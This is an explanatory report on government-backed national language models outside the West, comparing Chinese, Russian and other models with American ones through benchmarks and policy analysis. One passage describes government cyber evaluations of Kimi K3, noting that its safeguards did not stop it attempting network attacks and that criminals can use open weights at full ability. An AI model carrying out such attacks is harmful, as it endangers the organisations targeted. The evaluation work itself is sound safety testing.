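# National AI language models outside the West and the argument that regulation is pointless because rivals will build anyway

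## What is a national language model, and how are models compared?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It is the part of a chatbot such as ChatGPT that produces the answers. A national language model is one that a government pays for, hosts or sponsors so that the country has a model of its own. The label fits some cases loosely. China's best models come from commercial companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, though CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, counts them as part of a state-backed system that also includes chips and data centres.

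The first national chatbots appeared in 2023, within months of ChatGPT. Baidu launched Ernie Bot in China, the Russian state-controlled bank Sber launched GigaChat, and a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released the Falcon models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. According to its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), the index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 in 67 countries by mid-2026. Roughly a third of the projects build or adapt models. Nepal, Ghana and Papua New Guinea joined the index in the first half of 2026.

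The race argument is that a country should not regulate AI because its rivals will build the same systems anyway. The futility version is that rules prevent no harm, since the rivals will cause it, and the lost-lead version is that rules give the rivals the lead.

### From text to chatbot

A language model starts as a huge set of random numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the developer runs text through the model in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its flagship model of that spring, lists 33 trillion tokens of pre-training text for the larger version. Predicting text well requires grammar, facts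 and a fair amount of reasoning, and the parameters come to encode all of these.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two main methods: supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. During post-training, a developer also settles much of what the assistant refuses to do and how it talks about subjects such as disputed borders. Post-training usually needs less computing than pre-training, so a country can change a good deal about a model it didn't build.

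Distillation is a shortcut in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it helps a follower catch up but cannot by itself advance the frontier (the most capable publicly released models at a given date).

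### Size and cost

Developers advertise models by their number of parameters, which can be misleading because most large models now use only some of their parameters on each token. These models have a mixture-of-experts design, which *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes as replacing a block of the network with many smaller "expert" networks and a gate that sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion, about 3%, on any one token. A.X K1, a South Korean model from a consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom, has 519 billion and uses 33 billion.

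*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the amount of calculation depends on the number of active parameters, while memory has to hold all the parameters, active or not. A.X K1 therefore does less arithmetic per token than an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model, which uses every parameter for every token. But a ministry that wants to host it still needs servers with enough memory for all 519 billion parameters.

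Compute, the chips and processing time that go into a model, sets most of the price. A standard rule of thumb for pre-training is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

For A.X K1, which trained on about 10 trillion tokens, this gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro it gives about 10²⁵, five times as many. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the public page of the index, records that A.X K1's pre-training occupied between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days. That is around two million chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a related Nvidia chip, and at that price the run would cost something like $3 million to $8 million. (SK Telecom procured its own chips, so its real bill looks different.)

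Almost any state could probably afford that, but the final run is only a small part of what developers spend on compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went into the final runs of released models. The rest went into experiments, generating training data and unreleased models. Two Chinese companies that disclosed their accounts when they went public show a similar pattern on far smaller budgets. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year, about 23% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, about 12% of it on final runs. Followers can see what worked for the leader, so they should be able to skip many experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share fits that idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

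Budgets vary enormously. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, a figure that covers serving users as well as research. By contrast, the founder of Votee AI in Hong Kong told Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, that his company trained its Cantonese model for around $250,000.

### The ladder of national effort

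A government that wants a chatbot for its schools or ministries has four broad options, in rising order of cost.

A country can use a foreign model through the provider's website or programming interface. This is cheap and gives access to the best available models, but the provider sets the price and the rules, receives the queries, and can end the service.

A country can adapt a model with open weights, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters, also called weights, for anyone to download, run and modify. A national team trains the model further on local text and runs the result on its own servers. Most model projects in the CNAS index that name their starting point work this way. Meta's Llama is the most common base, and projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates have used Alibaba's Qwen. The developer can't take back a downloaded copy, so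 the country can keep using it even if relations worsen. But the country has no right to the next version and often knows little about the text used to train the original.

A developer can train a national model from scratch, starting from random parameters and choosing all the data itself. According to CNAS, such models make up about 40% of all model projects, a new high, and all of them lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. A weak general model can still be good at one job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, Switzerland's from-scratch model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than a version of Llama.

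Finally, it can own the data centres and chips as well. Infrastructure makes up 59% of the projects in the index, but the extent of ownership varies. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion sovereign cloud has more than 4,000 chips inside the emirate's borders, but the chips are Nvidia's and the cloud is Oracle's. Designing and manufacturing advanced chips at home is much harder, and few states attempt it.

Programmes mix these levels. A country may run an adapted version of Llama in a state data centre, while SK Telecom trained a model from scratch on imported chips.

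### Sovereign AI and the reasons for it

Governments call all of this "sovereign AI", by which they mean controlling some or all of the models, data, chips and data centres they rely on. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) acknowledges that the term has no agreed definition. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes a spectrum, with countries reaching different degrees of control over different components. CNAS needs a stricter test to count projects, so its index includes only those with government backing, an explicit link to national strategy and substantial public money.

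Language is the most natural reason to build a national model. Models perform worse in languages that are rare in their training text, including some with many speakers. Korean and Cantonese have around 80 million speakers each by Gordon's count, and Indonesian has more than 200 million. Most official strategies also cite culture, but the evidence for that reason is weaker than the rhetoric. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) tested homegrown and foreign models on 787 questions in six languages, including Korean, Thai and Norwegian. The questions covered local history, traditions and popular culture as well as basic knowledge, and the homegrown models did not consistently do better. Several of the models date from 2024, so newer ones may have improved.

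Security is another reason countries build their own models. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad, and Chatham House, the London policy institute, finds that this worries US allies too. A Canadian government white paper raised the problem in November 2025. A related fear is losing access to someone else's model altogether. Votee's founder says he does not want to be "tethered to anybody else who can turn it off", and CNAS says this fear is why more countries now train models from scratch.

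Governments also have economic motives. Japan hopes to raise productivity as its workforce shrinks, and the United Arab Emirates wants to replace oil and gas revenue. Prestige is harder to document because governments seldom admit to seeking it, but South Korea's stated goal is to become one of the top three AI powers. In *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares Europe's spending on language resources with the older practice of building states by building national languages. Authoritarian governments also want to control what chatbots tell their citizens.

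These reasons call for different levels of effort. Adapting an existing model may be enough to improve its Thai or Indonesian. Running a downloaded model on a domestic server keeps data in the country, and the model keeps working if the supplier withdraws. Only a state that distrusts the original training, or wants the expertise for its own sake, has a strong reason to train a model from scratch. Hardly any of these reasons requires the best model in the world. Chatham House concludes that only the United States and China are trying to dominate the frontier. Most of the 184 projects therefore have other purposes and should not be counted as competitors in a race.

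### What "non-Western" covers

"Non-Western" here means outside North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Russia counts as non-Western despite its European territory. Japan and South Korea also count as non-Western, although both are treaty allies of the United States.

One reason to include American allies is that they behave like the other countries. The strategist behind South Korea's AI investment plan has called for control of every layer of the AI stack and for freedom from the "neo-imperialism" of the contest between Washington and Beijing, and CNAS expects that even America's closest allies will refuse to depend on it completely. Another reason is that Japan and the United Arab Emirates together account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that governments in the index have disclosed. The race argument also applies to allies more than its advocates tend to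 notice, because if a rule in Washington or Brussels pushes development elsewhere, it could move to Seoul or Tokyo.

### How models are compared

Models are most often compared using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. A model's score is the share it gets right. GPQA-Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions. Benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, but they become less useful over time. Once the leading models all score above 90%, the test barely separates them. Questions also leak into training text, a problem called contamination, and a high score may then reflect memorized answers. Even scores without contamination tend to overstate how useful a model is in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this discrepancy the "evaluation gap".

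Human preference rankings compare models on users' own requests instead of fixed questions. On LMArena, the best-known site, a visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, much as chess federations convert game results. These ratings reflect what people like, including tone and formatting, and are a poor guide to whether a model can find a software flaw or check a proof.

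A gap in points on either kind of test is hard to interpret. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's annual AI Index, put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Both figures can be right, because a small difference in score may take months of progress to make up.

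To express a gap in months, an evaluator first combines many benchmarks into one scale. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from school examinations. It treats each model *i* as a student with ability θ and each task *j* as a question with difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

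It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and rescales them so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. In its April 2026 tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, the OpenAI model should succeed more than nine times in ten. Finally, it looks up when the best American model was at the Chinese model's current level, which was about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.

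DeepSeek's published scores had pointed to a much smaller gap. CAISI read them as placing the model level with American models only two months old, although *DeepSeek-V4* itself estimated a lag of three to six months. This discrepancy could arise without anyone faking scores. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, but the two chose different sets of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, which is public, the DeepSeek model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. Contamination could explain part of why the gap is wider on PortBench. Another possible reason is that scores on GPQA-Diamond are already close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a gap. The scores alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

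An outside evaluator can have interests too, and CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick tests after seeing the results, but the set may still have been unfair. The measured gap also depends on which skills are tested. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber skills alone. Both figures measure how long followers took to reach a level the leaders had already passed, and they may need more or less time to reach the leaders' current level.

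## How far are Chinese models behind the American frontier?

Both versions of the race argument depend on how close the rivals are. If China's best models are only weeks behind, almost any delay could cost the United States its lead, and a Chinese company would soon offer any ability that American rules keep off the market. A lag of a year would weaken both claims. Estimates published in 2026 range from "a matter of weeks" to nine months, and several are expressed as percentages instead. Together, they suggest that Chinese models trailed released American ones by roughly four to eight months on broad sets of tests that include unfamiliar problems, and by about one to three months on everyday coding and office work.

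### Who builds the Chinese models

DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi, and the e-commerce group Alibaba makes Qwen. Dozens of other companies build competitive models, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan, which released its first in June 2026.

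The best Chinese model rarely stays the best for long. In April, CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro the strongest Chinese model it had tested. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was ahead on several rankings by June, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed it in July. A measurement of any one company's gap therefore goes out of date quickly. This turnover also means that China would stay close to the frontier if one or two of these companies failed.

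None of these is a national model in the way that Abu Dhabi's Falcon is. The Chinese state mostly steers private companies, partly through guidance funds, which put public money into favoured industries. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026), private AI investment in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, though the guidance funds complicate the comparison. Competition within China is fierce, which would be unlikely under a single national programme. A Chinese news report, 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), counts more than 1,100 language models on the domestic market and cites an analyst who thinks the industry may not make a profit until 2030.

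Most of the leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist interviewed for DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), said this lets them "enlist the global AI community in improving and testing their models". Publishing weights also attracts users. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled about 85 trillion tokens in 30 days on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, more than any other model there. But Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in July that open models handle about a third of real-world AI use and bring in only 4% of the revenue. Some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which Epoch AI lists as available only through the company's programming interface.

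### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented Nvidia chips, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and published the results on 1 May 2026. It used nine tests in five areas. The hacking test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 difficult security puzzles. SWE-Bench Verified tests software repair, and FrontierScience mixes science-olympiad problems with pieces of doctoral-level research. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and the three mathematics tests come from student competitions.

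| Area | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
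| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All areas | Ability score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI calculated the ability score using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. It gave the five areas equal weight and fitted the scale to 35 models and 16 tests. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each have a margin of error of 28 points, far too small to explain the 460-point difference between them. The resulting lag of about eight months matches the longer trend between American and Chinese models, so V4 Pro left the gap about the same.

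Nearly all of the gap comes from three tests. DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by 39 points on the hacking puzzles, 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2. On the other six tests it is at most seven points behind, and it ties on one mathematics test. CAISI built the hacking puzzles and PortBench itself, and ARC-AGI-2 uses tasks that the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish.

This makes the secrecy of the tests a serious objection. Nobody outside CAISI can check whether PortBench is a fair sample of programming work, or whether its tasks happen to suit American models. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's 32% hacking score from a subset of the puzzles, and that test is the only one in the cyber area. CAISI's parent department has a declared interest as well. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, promised to "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI" when it announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek.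 But unpublished tests largely avoid contamination. The best check on CAISI's results is to compare them with those of other testers, who find largely the same weaknesses.

The cost comparison is easier to fault. CAISI excluded every American model that performed much worse than DeepSeek or charged much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher, counting only tasks that both models solved. That is a fair way to compare costs at equal ability. But many customers are choosing between a cheap, slightly weaker model and an expensive leader, and CAISI's filter leaves out that choice. Mozilla made this comparison in September. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the best open model scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable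 5 on one popular index, at 30% of the price.

### Kimi K3's cyber abilities

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint assessment of the model's hacking skills, which they updated in August. The assessment is a partial check on CAISI's earlier work because it involves a second government, a different Chinese model and a public test.

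ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into an attack. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) scored Kimi K3 at 32% and GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, at 24%. The test's last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. Kimi K3 did not reach it on any of the flaws, while the strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 on average.

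The evaluators also used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

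UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended companies once someone gives it initial access, because the test network has no defenders, sets off no alarms and contains a deliberate route in. They call the results preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating has a wide margin of error because it rests on ExploitBench alone. Even so, the pattern matches CAISI's findings on DeepSeek, with Chinese models improving quickly at hacking but remaining well behind the leading American models.

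Safeguards may matter as much as ability to the argument that regulation is pointless because rivals will build anyway. To measure the American models' full ability, the evaluators switched off system-level safeguards that are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal can download Kimi K3 and use its full ability, but would run into refusals when paying for a stronger American model. The difference in what attackers can use is therefore smaller than the difference in scores.

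### Where the percentages come from

The 2.7% gap that newspapers quote comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The figure is based on ratings on LMArena. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

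That percentage means very little, because the zero on a rating scale is arbitrary. If the site subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the same two models would be 8.4% apart, but visitors would prefer each of them as often as before. Under the usual chess rating formula, a 39-point lead means the American model should win about 56% of its contests with the Chinese one. That is a small advantage, and Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high ranking on the site may partly reflect tuning for the site.

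Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, measures the gap using LiveBench, a public ranking based on puzzles and practical tasks. It put the gap at 15% early in 2026 and 9% in May. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported the figure for June. Bloomberg's 5 October update lowered the gap to 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. 观察者网 gives the scores behind that figure: 81.1 for the DeepSeek model and 83.4 for Anthropic's best. China Daily's 3% figure, published four days later, is the same Bloomberg estimate and not independent evidence. Robert Lea, the analyst who wrote the October report, cautioned that such rankings change.

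Mozilla also published a figure of 3% in July, but for the gap between open and closed models, wherever their developers are based. Since the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, reporters often treat this as the gap between Chinese and American models.

### How 3% and eight months can both be true

Suppose three American models and one Chinese model take two tests, an easy one that all four nearly pass and a harder one. The scores here are invented.

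| Model | Released | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| American A | January | 94% | 50% |
| American B | May | 96% | 60% |
| American C | September | 97% | 67% |
| Chinese D | September | 94% | 50% |

In September, the Chinese model is three points behind the best American one on the easy test. That gap can also be described as eight months, because the Chinese model's scores equal those of a model from January. On the hard test, the Chinese model and the best American one are 17 points apart.

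CAISI's scale is based on odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The same improvement on that scale therefore adds more points to the score on the hard test than on the easy one. Between January and September, the American leader's odds of solving a task roughly double on both tests. Doubling the odds raises the score from 50% to 67% on the hard test, but only from 94% to 97% on the easy one.

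A percentage gap can also shrink when the trailing country isn't catching up. If both countries keep improving at this pace, the leader will score about 98.5% on the easy test the following May and the Chinese model will score 97%. The gap will have halved to 1.5 points, but the lag will still be eight months.

This explains a good deal about tests such as GPQA-Diamond, where the leaders score above 90%. It explains less of Bloomberg's 3% figure, because the top models on LiveBench score in the low 80s and still have room to improve. LiveBench's different mix of skills is probably a more important factor. V4.1 Flash is also newer than the model CAISI tested, so some of the narrowing may well be real.

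### Why estimates in months disagree

Converting scores to months removes the ceiling problem, but the answer still depends on the tests. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. The tracker in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* put it 2.2 months behind, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It measures the gap from the first closed model to reach the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite ranking from a private testing firm. By the same method, DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, was almost ten months behind.

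The same disagreement arose over Kimi K3 in July. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute who said the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), measured the lag on two indexes. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which fits the analyst's claim. A preliminary score put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which uses item response theory, as CAISI does.

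The two indexes measure different things. According to scaling01, tasks for software agents and short programming problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which also did not account for how hard each test was. That makes it a reasonable measure of everyday usefulness, but less suited to finding the limits of a model's ability. Moonshot's own choice of tests has a similar weakness, since none of the 35 results it published for Kimi K3 covered hacking, biology, chemistry or very long documents. Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, when Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

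Mozilla's September figure of 4.4 months is based on task horizons. A model's task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that it completes in half of its attempts. The research group METR collects these measurements, and Mozilla fitted its own trend to them. By scaling01's figures, horizons in software engineering double about every four months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that the leader can handle tasks roughly twice as long. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's average lag of four months for open models since January.

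Gaps measured in points and in months can be hard to reconcile, even on a single index. Epoch AI measured an average gap of eight points between open and closed models over the same period. It also found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points should take about seven months to make up. For eight points to equal four months, the frontier must have moved faster than usual in 2026, perhaps in a few large jumps. In the longer comparison of Chinese and American models, the lag averaged seven months but ranged from four to 14.

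Chinese experts' assessments are also mixed. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the gap was two or three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough and had since shrunk to two or three months. In the same article, Yu Xiaohui, who used to head a Chinese government research academy, said Chinese models still had weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use. DeepSeek did badly in similar areas in CAISI's tests.

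The highest recent estimate is partly a forecast. On 27 November Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation could cause Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind. This is compatible with a lag of three or four months today. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* adds that the gap might widen because American companies are using AI to speed up the development of their next models.

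### Models that the labs keep private

All of these figures compare released models, and developers have better ones in-house. Anthropic's employees had access to a model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company launched it on 7 April under a restricted programme, Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5, which scaling01 rates as almost equally capable, in early June. For about three and a half months, then, Anthropic had a model that comparisons of generally available products would have missed. (The February version may have been weaker than the one it launched.)

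Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so the private gap is wider than the public one only if American companies hold theirs back for longer. scaling01 thinks they do, because they test more thoroughly for safety, which might add a month, and because the law on releasing models with dangerous skills was unsettled. This is informed guesswork, but outsiders can't do much better. The difference between the two gaps matters for the lost-lead version of the race argument, because a rule that delays a release without delaying research narrows the public gap but still lets the developer use its more capable model.

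Looking backward can also understate how long Chinese models will take to match the American leader. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index, measured by how long ago American models had passed its level. But scaling01 extended the trend for Chinese models and estimated that they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. Using only the faster trends of Moonshot and Z.ai would move the estimate to the end of December 2026, still much more than five months after the launch.

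### The models of October to December 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it 55 points on the Intelligence Index and fourth place. Schock (2026), in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*, reports that this was three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and 11 above Kimi K3. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, notes that it also beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anyone can now download the weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, but running the model requires hardware that can handle its 2.8 trillion parameters.

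Artificial Analysis revises its index, so scores from different months are not directly comparable. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* records that Kimi K3 had 57 points in August, when the index combined nine tests. By October the index had ten tests and the same model had 44. Comparing Kimi K3's August score with K3.1 Pro's October score would make Moonshot's newer model look worse than the older one.

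The newest figures, from 4 December, are in EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed American model with a lag of 93 days, but is 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index. In October it was only three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The gap most likely grew because several stronger American models were released in between. Moonshot's previous 11-point gain took 14 weeks. Another gain like that would bring it to the level of December's leaders around the end of January 2027, though one jump between two models is weak evidence of a trend.

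## What has Russia built under sanctions?

Russia has a stronger motive than most countries to build its own language models. Sanctions have kept many Western companies out since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and American export controls block legal sales of advanced chips. Two companies have still trained large models from scratch: Sber, the state-controlled bank that makes GigaChat, and Yandex, which runs the country's main search engine and the voice assistant Alice. By the developers' own figures, Yandex's newest model beats a larger Chinese one on questions about Russia, and Sber's flagship roughly matches a DeepSeek model released seven months earlier on a broader set of tests.

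### A weak start

Yandex added its first YandexGPT model to its assistant, Alice, in May 2023 and claimed that Alice could now brainstorm "nearly as effectively as a human expert". Sber launched GigaChat the same spring. By November 2024, Sber's best model scored 80% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Dubow (2025), in *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language*, pointed out that American models had reached that score more than a year earlier. He blamed the lag on sanctions, the flight of Russian programmers and the country's isolation since the annexation of Crimea.

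*GigaChat Family* (2025) describes Sber's models in detail. The open-weight ones were poor at programming. The better of the two chat versions solved 38% of the problems in a test called HumanEval, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 solved 85%. Sber's model was also slightly behind Qwen on a Russian version of MMLU, but it scored 69% to Qwen's 37% on RuBQ, a set of factual questions in Russian.

Sber's closed flagship, GigaChat 2 MAX, scored 87% on HumanEval. In *Import AI 417*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Sber to some degree, found the jump from 38% improbably large and distrusted the closed model's scores. But the 38% came from a different model, and 87% was hardly extraordinary when an open Qwen model had 85%. A rival's test also supports Sber's reporting on one benchmark. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), from a team at T-Bank, measured GigaChat 2 MAX at 14% on T-Math, a set of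 Russian olympiad-style problems, and Sber itself later published 13%. Both figures are well below the 54% scored by T-Bank's own model, which reasons at length before it answers.

### GigaChat 3 and 3.1

Sber then built a much bigger model, GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, which has 702 billion parameters and uses 36 billion on each token. It published the weights in November 2025, as Business Report's *Europe’s largest open-source AI release* (2025) reported. The extra size helped little at first. In Sber's own tests, the preview scored about one point higher than GigaChat 2 MAX on average and did worse in head-to-head comparisons of answers.

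GigaChat 3.1 Ultra followed in March 2026. It is the same size as its predecessor but has better data and more post-training, and its T-Math score doubled to 30%. The model card, written by the developer, shows it beating DeepSeek V3-0324, then a year old, by almost three points on average. But on the eleven tests for which the card lists both models, the lead is only 1.8 points (66.6% to 64.8%), and most of the difference comes from T-Math. GigaChat trailed DeepSeek by one point on MMLU in Russian and by four points in English.

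### How to read the GigaChat 3.5 scores

Sber launched GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in July 2026 and pitched it at coding, mathematics and work with long documents (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*). It is smaller, with 432 billion parameters, of which 28 billion are in use at a time. The main claim on its model card is that its base model, the version before post-training, beats two DeepSeek base models on the average of eleven general tests. The last row below leaves out two of those tests.

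| Test | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.28 | 88.68 | 87.47 |
| MMLU-Pro | 74.54 | 65.86 | 62.43 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30.81 | 22.73 | 22.22 |
| Average of all eleven | 72.3 | 71.9 | 71.5 |
| Average without MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond | 76.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |

GigaChat scores lower than each DeepSeek model on six of the eleven tests, including MMLU. Its average is higher only because it leads by so much on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond.

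The GPQA-Diamond margin means almost nothing. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%, and both DeepSeek models scored less than that. With only 198 questions, even GigaChat's 31% could be luck. CAISI measured the finished DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90% on the same test. The most likely explanation is that the base models couldn't apply their knowledge in this set-up without post-training.

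MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more answer options, is better evidence. Sber doesn't seem to have understated DeepSeek's score, because *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's technical report on its new model, gives V4 Flash 66.5%. But the advantage disappears after post-training, when DeepSeek V3.2 scores 81% and GigaChat scores 76%. Sber's training data has included trillions of synthetic tokens, many of them questions with answers, which may have made its base model unusually good at exams without giving it more knowledge.

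The base model also leads both DeepSeek models on average, by about three points in mathematics and five to six in coding. These scores are again for a version that hardly anyone will use as a chatbot.

The card's comparison of finished models is more useful. In it, Sber reports that GigaChat averaged 60.1 over 15 tests, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2. GigaChat did better on the six tests in Russian, averaging 69.5 to DeepSeek's 67.8, and worse on the other nine, averaging 53.9 to DeepSeek's 56.5. GigaChat's worst result was 13% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a computer's command line; DeepSeek scored 29%.

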